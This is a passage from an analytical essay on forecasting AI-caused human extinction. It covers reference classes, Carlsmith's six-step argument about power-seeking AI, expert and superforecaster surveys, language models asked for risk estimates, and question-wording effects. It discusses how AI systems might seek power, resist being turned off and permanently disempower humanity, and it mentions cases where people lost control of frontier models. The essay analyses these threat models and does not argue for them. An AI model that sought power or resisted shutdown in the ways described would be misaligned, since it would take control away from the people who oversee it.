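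The highest estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest. Freitas-Groff's overall range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above 50%. Smaller choices, such as how to average the cases, also affect the estimates. The 6.7% for displaced species is an arithmetic average of very unequal cases, and a geometric average gives 0.5%.

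The 3.9% for inventions may look odd, since no invention has wiped out humanity. It comes from the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record before counting, which is a standard way to avoid concluding that something will never happen because it hasn't happened yet. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next invention is

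0.5 / (n + 1).

The same history gives a risk estimate of about 6% when the list has seven threatening inventions and 0.6% when it has 81. These estimates are close to the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range for this class.

A passage on Hanania's website shows how much the estimate can depend on which past cases are counted. One person counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and gets a base rate of about 0%. Another counts about a dozen times that a humanlike species gave rise to a more intelligent one, which then wiped out its predecessor, and gets about 100%. Users of the forum LessWrong call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" and recommend avoiding it.

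The 100% figure is weakly supported. On one reading of the evidence, *Homo sapiens* caused the extinction of perhaps one of the 18 or so species in its genus, and climate change is a more likely cause for most of the others. None of those species designed its successor. Freitas-Groff replies to the tennis objection that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone needs to reach a high estimate. Someone who relies on what humans did to other animals should be much more worried than someone who relies on asteroids.

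*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses base rates in a similar way. None of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe of the size it considers, so the fact that AI is a technology can't by itself justify a forecast far above the historical rate. To justify a higher forecast, a forecaster has to identify something else about AI, preferably something it shares with past causes of catastrophe. Invasive species and humans are both common causes of extinction, which is one reason people keep comparing AI to a species.

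### Failed prophecies and human survival

Past predictions of doom form another reference class, and so far all of them have failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a century of them. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. The war did bring the bombing of cities, much as people had feared, but civilization recovered. Later forecasters expected radioactive fallout, overpopulation or the exhaustion of metals to destroy civilization.

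Palladium concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately. This concession is large because any list of extinction forecasts that survivors compile will contain only failures. Some of the warnings also led people to act. By Palladium's account, most wealthy countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s, so the pollution prophecy failed partly because people listened to it. The record does show that people predict doom readily, whether or not it is coming. The existence of predictions about AI is therefore weak evidence of danger, and a forecaster should look at the arguments behind them.

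Human survival is better evidence about the risk from natural hazards. By the constant-rate formula given earlier, a natural extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year would have left humanity less than a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about 10%. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) therefore concludes that the annual risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The calculation covers eruptions, impacts and natural hazards nobody has identified, because our ancestors lived with all of them.

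Nobody lived with a superintelligence during those 200,000 years, so humanity was equally likely to survive them whether superintelligence is harmless or deadly. That survival should therefore not change the odds of either hypothesis. The record of living with weaker AI is too short to help much. If AI had carried a 10% annual chance of extinction for the past four years, humanity would still have had a 66% chance of surviving them.

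### Carlsmith's six steps

When no past case fits, a forecaster can reason through what would have to happen. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this in unusual detail while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. The report divides one route to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

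1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. 65%
2. There are strong incentives to build them. 80%
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. 40%
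4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. 65%
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. 40%
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. 95%

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5%.

Carlsmith had specific reasons for the lower figures. On the third premise, he thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before deployment. On the fifth, he thought that a world that had suffered a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, might respond effectively before losing control altogether.

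Carlsmith estimates the chance of existential catastrophe, so a forecast of extinction by this route needs a seventh step, the chance that everyone dies if AI systems take over. If that chance were 50%, for example, the total would fall to 2.6%.

The next table shows how Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate changes when the probability of one premise moves by ten percentage points and the others stay the same. The last premise's probability can rise only to 100%.

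| Premise | Original figure | Total if ten points lower | Total if ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI is feasible | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Much harder to build safely | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Humanity loses control | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Counts as a catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| All six together | – | 1.6% | 12.7% |

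Changing one premise by ten points has little effect on the total, though it matters most for the premises with the lowest probabilities, because ten points is a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of 80%. Changing all six premises in the same direction has a much larger effect. An optimist and a pessimist who each differed from Carlsmith by ten points on every premise, in opposite directions, could reach totals that differ by a factor of eight. Carlsmith ran a wider version of this test, using low and high guesses for each premise, and got totals from about 1% to about 40%.

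In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new figures for the steps. Greater confidence that the technology is coming wouldn't be enough by itself to produce that increase. A reader who now puts the first premise at 100% and otherwise agrees with the original report would get 7.9%.

### The same total for opposite reasons

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The twelve whose reviews it published gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares), with a median of around 3%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called 5% much too low.

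Writing down the steps is useful even if you don't trust the final probability, because people can reach the same total from very different estimates. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at about 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that the technology would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of trillion-dollar failures if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave 90% to feasibility and 10% to such failures. If both became certain that the technology would be feasible by 2070 and kept their other estimates, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% and the engineer's would stay near 2.5%.

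Thorstad thought the technology was more likely than Carlsmith did. Nearly all of Thorstad's optimism came from assigning low probabilities to two steps, that safe systems would be difficult to build (0.1%) and that humanity would lose control (0.5%).

Twenty-one superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, also reviewed the report later. By May 2023 their median total was 1%. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises but much more optimistic about the rest. They put the chance of humanity losing control at 5%, compared with his 40%. They also gave a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, compared with his 95%. This last disagreement is at least partly about ethics, so skill at short-term forecasting may not help much to resolve it.

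### How a chain goes wrong

Multiplying is valid even when the steps depend on each other, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Estimating such probabilities is hard. titotal recounts that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by listing six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. If Silver had given Trump a 90% chance at each of the last three stages, the total would have been 9%.

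The same thing can happen with AI. In a world that has reached Carlsmith's fifth premise, people have built systems that seek power, failed to notice or care, and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster imagining that world should expect its governments and companies to be worse at handling AI than they look today, and so more likely to fail again. Anyone who pictures today's institutions instead will give a figure that is too low. However, a disaster that size might also make people cooperate, which would lower the risk.

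People also tend to avoid probabilities near 100% because these feel overconfident, and the resulting error grows with the number of steps. Someone who believes each of six steps is 95% likely should reach 74% overall, but will get 38% if they cautiously write 85% for each. Carlsmith tried to check for this by compressing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Carlsmith admitted that this was a weak check because the six-premise version was already familiar. Merging steps can also hide how many things have to go wrong.

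Another check is to compare the product with a direct estimate of the overall risk. Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their median overall estimate. That gap doesn't prove that any one superforecaster was inconsistent, because a product of medians needn't equal the median of the products. Still, these comparisons suggest that readers shouldn't assume the multiplied figure is more careful just because it took more work.

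A chain also leaves out every other route to the same end. Carlsmith called the 5% a lower bound for this reason, and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that break one of the premises, such as scientists building a dangerous system out of curiosity when no strong incentive exists. Even that addition covers only AI systems that seek power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list human misuse, organizational failure and competition between developers as routes with causes of their own, and reject a single multiplication that covers them all. If two further routes carried a 3% risk each, independently of Carlsmith's and of each other, the total would be

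1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.97) = 10.6%.

Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong for catastrophe to occur, but Soares thinks it more natural to list things that must go right for humanity to survive. The choice matters a great deal for anyone who assigns middling probabilities. A person who gives 80% to each of six steps toward catastrophe gets a 26% risk, while giving 80% to each of six steps toward safety results in a 74% risk. It is therefore useful to build the chain both ways. If the probability of catastrophe from one chain and the probability of survival from the other don't add up to 100%, at least one of the lists is wrong or incomplete, or the person hasn't thought hard enough about the numbers.

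### Uncertainty inside the steps

Carlsmith's figures are single numbers, but nobody knows them that precisely. Bates, a health economist, argued that this uncertainty changes the assessment of the risk. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. The survey questions were adapted from Carlsmith's premises, but they dropped the 2070 deadline and concerned only catastrophe from an AI that had escaped human control.

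A computer then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilizations. Slightly more than half of Bates's simulated results fell below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The arithmetic mean was about 9.6%. Bates's headline figure, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

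The results are lopsided because the product of the steps can't exceed the lowest probability among them. If four steps are at 60%, one is at 10% and the sixth is certain, the product is only 1.3%. So when people's answers to each question vary widely, most of the products are small and a few large ones pull up the average. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that finding out whether we do is more useful than refining the average. In this analysis, the most useful question to study was whether an AI that had started seeking power could gain enough to disempower humanity.

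The arithmetic is correct, but readers of the essay raised good objections to the conclusions Bates drew from it. One was that random picking mixes the answers of people with very different views. If one person gives 10% to every step and another gives 99%, their own totals are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of 2.6%, although neither of them believes anything like that. Bates replied that the answers in the survey were only modestly correlated. But keeping each person's answers together nearly doubled the average, from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%.

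Another objection was to using the geometric mean of the odds for the headline figure of 1.6%. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your probability of disaster is then 25%, the ordinary average, and you should accept bets on that basis. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, which would lead you to turn down good bets. (Averaging different people's forecasts raises further questions.) Bates compared the 1.6% with an estimate of 18.7% that ignored uncertainty, but much of that difference comes from the choice of average. For somebody who needs one probability, the ordinary average of 9.6% is the better summary of Bates's simulation.

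The lopsidedness also depends on the chain of steps. Carlsmith's was the only suitable model Bates could find, and in it catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong. The same method applied to Soares's list of things that must go right would make low chances of survival typical. The result that "most worlds are low-risk" may therefore come largely from how one report arranged its premises, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a discovery about AI.

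### When the argument itself is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A published risk estimate supplies only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a convincing report puts it at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The formula gives

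(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

An assumed error rate of one in a thousand is fair to experts. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish errors in the theory, in the model built from it and in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. In a chain like Carlsmith's, the multiplication is easy to check, so most of the doubt is about the choice of premises.

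The correction matters most for tiny estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10^−40. Even if the chance of an error in the reasoning were only one in a million, and the chance of disaster given an error were also one in a million, the risk would be 10^−12. That is still very small, but it is 10^28 times larger than the physicist's figure. An independent second argument for safety could reduce the risk further, because both arguments would have to fail.

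Estimates that doom is nearly certain have the same weakness. If Yampolskiy's 99.9% rests on an argument with a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if the argument is flawed, the estimate drops to 95.4%. The odds of doom fall from 999 to 1 to about 21 to 1.

For estimates in the middle, Ord and colleagues say the correction is usually too small to matter, changing 10% to perhaps 10.001%. That assumes a flaw is unlikely. A chain of guesses about technology that doesn't yet exist deserves much less trust than a physics paper, and a reader might reasonably give Carlsmith's argument a 30% chance of missing something important. The reader then needs to estimate P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, and could use a reference class to do so. With Freitas-Groff's 0.005% for known extinction threats, Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes 3.6%. With the 6.7% for displaced species, it becomes 5.6%,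 if we ignore the difference between extinction and existential catastrophe. The thousandfold difference between the two classes therefore changes the answer less than twofold. If the reader started from Thorstad's 0.00002% with the same 30% doubt, the choice between those classes would determine almost the whole estimate.

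## Choosing which experts to ask

Counting past cases and multiplying the probabilities of steps both depend on judgment, so a forecaster has to decide whose judgment to use. It is hard to say who the experts on extinction by superintelligence are, because hardly anyone has all the relevant knowledge and skills. AI engineers know how today's systems behave and how fast they are improving. People who study AI risk know the arguments about how control could fail, while good forecasters know how to turn scattered evidence into a probability. Diplomats and emergency planners have seen how governments respond, or fail to respond, to dangers.

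Nobody has had practice predicting human extinction. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, jointly concluded that people develop it only where events follow regular patterns and they can find out whether their judgments were right. A chess player gets that feedback after every game, but someone who has thought about human extinction for twenty years has never had any. The University College London team that surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers were valuable as a guide to what these people worry about, not as predictions.

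One way to divide the work is by Carlsmith's six premises. AI engineers could judge whether the technology is feasible, and alignment researchers could judge how hard it is to build safely. Someone who has studied how governments respond to disasters could judge whether a trillion dollars of damage would make them act in time. But each answer depends on the others. A former minister asked to predict how a government would respond to a rogue AI must first imagine the AI, and may picture something like a bad computer virus.

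The Council on Foreign Relations ran into this problem in July 2026, when it surveyed 350 foreign policy experts. Of those who answered a question about who would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, 46% expected a few actors and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. The Council thinks the split probably reflects a disagreement about whether adding data and computing power will keep improving AI, which is an engineering question outside the respondents' expertise in how states behave.

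### How much the choice of group matters

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 attendees gave, for publication, their probabilities of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half the answers fell between 14% and 50%. The lowest was 5%, which would have been a typical answer among the AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that only half of those researchers gave 5% or more to a similar outcome with no deadline.

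The Summit question did not mention AI, so the 25% may also include risks from nuclear war and pandemics. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war following a collapse of civilization. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. People who expected AI to be able to automate over 90% of jobs sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so disagreement about timing accounts for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

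A critic of the survey objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by leading believers in those ideas, and then polled them. One organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but agreed that the event selected for a particular outlook. The survey is a useful record of what leaders in this work think, but it is poor evidence that outsiders should share their worry, because most of the respondents were already worried when they were invited.

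National security professionals gave lower probabilities, even for a much smaller disaster. In a September survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% of respondents thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050 (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026). If everybody answered the question, more than half put the chance below 5%. The institute defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, fewer than the 14.9 million excess deaths the World Health Organization estimated for the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic.

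Even so, about 61% of these respondents thought the risk was at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. Only 40% gave a probability of 5% or more, so at least 21% thought the risk had reached their limit even though they put it below 5%. It is reasonable to set a limit that low for a disaster on this scale.

The Institute for Security and Technology chose practitioners because, as *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) argues, decision-makers' beliefs about AI matter as much as the models' capabilities. That is a good reason to survey officials, but it doesn't make them good forecasters of AI. In the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, describes respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human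 control within ten years. The press release gives a milder result, with 33% expecting AI to escape human control irretrievably in that time. Tkeshelashvili also pointed out that the survey closed before several incidents in which people lost control of frontier models, so the same group might be more worried now.

Surveys about policy are even harder to compare with forecasts. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in an autumn survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could support that because 1% of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, while someone who puts it at 30% could oppose it if they think less careful developers would take over. Comparing the figure with a survey of probabilities also requires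 knowing which researchers answered and how many declined.

### Knowing the arguments and being worried

A fairer comparison asks different groups identically worded questions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's average rating.

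| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

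Field's survey used artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, while safety researchers gave very different ones. But every average in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so the group probably had only seven people. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the work.

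Field's best-known result is that 78% of respondents (77% in the table of results) agreed with the mild statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the same survey, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that engineers ought to worry about a danger and also that newspapers exaggerate it.

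The survey's abstract also says that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the tendency for different goals to lead to the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. The detailed results show that this figure is too low. In them, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The remaining 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

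People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks were overstated (correlation −0.23). The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those familiar with it thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, an engineer who assumes that AIs will always have an off switch would become more concerned after learning why a system might resist being turned off. But knowledge of the research could also correlate with concern because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, or because people who join a community pick up its vocabulary and its worry together.

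There is a similar pattern among philosophers. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, over 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned toward theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. Few people on either side would change their minds because of these percentages, since a theist could say that the specialists know the arguments best and an atheist could say that believers are more likely to choose the subject.

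Two other results from Field's survey are evidence against the view that skepticism comes mainly from ignorance. Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AIs, so many people evidently accept much of the idea without knowing its name. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a skeptic could just as easily argue that worry comes from not knowing the engineering.

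Field also ran a small experiment that could, in principle, distinguish between the two interpretations. Each respondent read a randomly assigned text, either a short passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, so each text had about 22 readers, and the reading took less than five minutes. The result suggests a single passage doesn't change many minds. A trial that randomly assigned researchers to a semester-long course would be a much better test of whether knowledge raises concern.

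The response rate, about 10%, leaves room for another kind of selection. If people who agree with a statement are k times as likely to reply as people who don't, then

odds among everyone invited = odds among those who replied / k.

Agreement of 77% is odds of about 3.3 to 1. If concerned researchers were twice as likely as others to answer Field's email, the odds for everyone invited would be half that, or 63% agreement. If they were three times as likely, agreement would be 53%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but paying a random sample of the people who ignored the email to fill in a much shorter form would help to estimate it.

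### Employers, funders and silence

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Twenty of the 25 named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That 80% can't be generalized to all AI researchers because of how the 25 were recruited. The interviewers invited 182 people. Of the 25 who took part, seven were found by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, several of them on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues do not claim a consensus, and the interviews are more useful for understanding why researchers disagree than for estimating how many agree.

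Researchers at frontier AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. A former company researcher attributed this difference to insiders having watched progress overturn one objection after another. Events since the interviews support the company researchers' view. OpenAI's models have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This is a good reason to listen to insiders about the speed of progress, but a weaker reason to trust their views on whether governments would react in time or whether anyone would survive if they didn't.

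Working at an AI company may also influence people's views less than it seems. Some interviewees said that "deep believers" in powerful AI often leave universities for the companies. If believers leave and doubters stay, views at companies and universities will diverge even if nobody changes their mind.

Money can lead people to overstate or understate the risk. Skeptical interviewees pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and gain from exaggerating what their systems can do. A company that wants to avoid regulation also gains from calling those systems safe. Many organizations that study extinction risk depend on donors who take it seriously. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the national security survey. Scientific American reports the complaint that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources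 and has increasingly focused on AI, draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The people who make that complaint often study those harms, so they also have an interest in where attention goes.

A statement from someone with a financial interest may still be true. Its value as evidence depends on how likely they would have been to say it without believing it. If a company's spokesperson would call its product safe in any case, the claim shouldn't change a forecaster's estimate. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger publicly supported him while still working at Anthropic. Both had something to lose, so they are more likely to have meant what they said. They could still be wrong, and because they worked at the same company, they may have learned their views from the same colleagues.

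Some experts keep their views to themselves. One of the 25 interviewees said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another said they feared losing funding. Company researchers, by contrast, said their leaders brought the subject up and encouraged staff to discuss it, so doubters there may be the ones who stay quiet. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that respondents in its own field strongly favored mandatory regulation when they could answer anonymously, but few called for it in public.

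Worried people may also understate their worry. After a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, one commenter recalled giving unusually low probabilities for the early arrival of transformative AI when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. The person who ran the survey worked at one of five leading organizations and had expected at least 80% of their safety researchers to see a better than 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organizations who replied, only 11 (58%) did, so the person had misjudged what they thought, or at least what they were willing to write down.

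AI company insiders had become more outspoken by September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that Neel Nanda called his own estimate of at least 10% "ridiculously high". But public statements are a poor substitute for a survey. *Pacing the Frontier* warns of AI that advances beyond human control and asks the US government to support work on ways to slow development if necessary. It gives no probability of extinction, and its 1,171 signatures don't show how many colleagues read it and disagreed. A better way to get a forecast from these companies would be to survey randomly chosen staff anonymously and publish how many refused.

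### Language models as respondents

Language models are much easier to recruit than human experts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk asked each model five times for a probability, a range, a main cause and a short explanation. The median probability was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the 1,321 human researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%.

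Kauk concludes that the language models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Treating them as agreement among 241 experts would be like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Developers train the models on much of the same text, including published estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, and then adjust them by similar methods. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

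A little algebra shows why the number of models doesn't help. Suppose that t is the best estimate anyone could make from the evidence available today, and that model i gives

x_i = t + s + e_i,

where s is an error that all the models share and e_i is that model's own error. Averaging many models makes their separate errors mostly cancel. The answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so with 241 models those errors would move the average by only about 4.6/√241, or 0.3 points. The shared error doesn't shrink at all, and it has no effect on the spread. If t were really 50%, every model could be about 40 points too low and they would still agree just as closely. The same is true of people, which is one reason to be careful with a group such as the Summit attendees, who read many of the same things.

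Other details of the study also suggest that the models' estimates have a common source. Models released since March 2026 agreed with one another more closely than older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points instead of 5.5, but their average estimate was no higher or lower. More reasoning before the answer also barely changed the estimate, although it raised the top of the range they gave. If the models had reached 10% by working through the problem, more reasoning would probably have changed the estimate more.

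The models' answers don't simply reflect opinion in the developer's country. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China mostly dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion, yet models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher risk estimates than models from American developers did.

Price made more of a difference. A typical model's estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to about 13% for the most expensive, which are usually more capable. More capable models may be better at evaluating the arguments, or they may have been trained on more writing by worried people or trained differently in how to discuss AI risk. Kauk proposes testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published ones out of the training data. An estimate of 10% from a model trained that way would be more informative than estimates from another 241 models trained on published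 ones.

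## Wording the question and the answer scale

The question that Kauk put to 241 language models came from the best-known survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and the number made headlines around the world. But AI Impacts had worded the question in several ways, and the answers differed. In another study, a different answer scale lowered the public's estimates by a factor of more than half a million. Anyone who uses a survey estimate needs some idea of how much the wording and answer scale affected it.

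### Three versions of one question

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, found email addresses for 20,066 of them and wrote to them all in October 2023. About 1,600 of the addresses didn't work. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on risk wouldn't affect whether they took part. A total of 2,778 researchers answered, or 15% of those with working addresses.

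To keep the survey short, each person saw a random selection of the questions. Everyone who reached the extinction question got one of three versions. All three asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline. The table shows the results, most of them from the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

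| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. None of these figures is a probability of extinction alone, since every version of the question also covers disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says the share of the probability that belongs to literal extinction is unknown and may be low, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out disempowerment and gave 5% as the figure for AI becoming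 uncontrollable, although that version of the question got 10%.

AI Impacts has since released its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The disputes about method concern the 2023 figures.

### A part that came out larger than the whole

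Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the more general one, and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher for the question about control. The same thing had happened in 2022, when the medians were the same and the means were 20.5% and 15.7%.

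Each researcher answered only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance. If every researcher had a settled and consistent probability for both events, each would rate the broad event at least as likely as the narrow one, and the group averages should come out in that order too. They came out reversed. The standard errors of the two means are about 0.6 and 1.0 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, less than one time in a hundred. The wording must have changed people's answers.

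Naming a cause can raise probability estimates for much the same reason that added detail produces the conjunction fallacy. The phrase about control gives readers a way for AI to cause extinction, while people who read only "future AI advances" have to think of one themselves. In 1994 Amos Tversky, who had helped to demonstrate that fallacy, and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the description of an event and give a higher probability to descriptions that bring more supporting evidence to mind.

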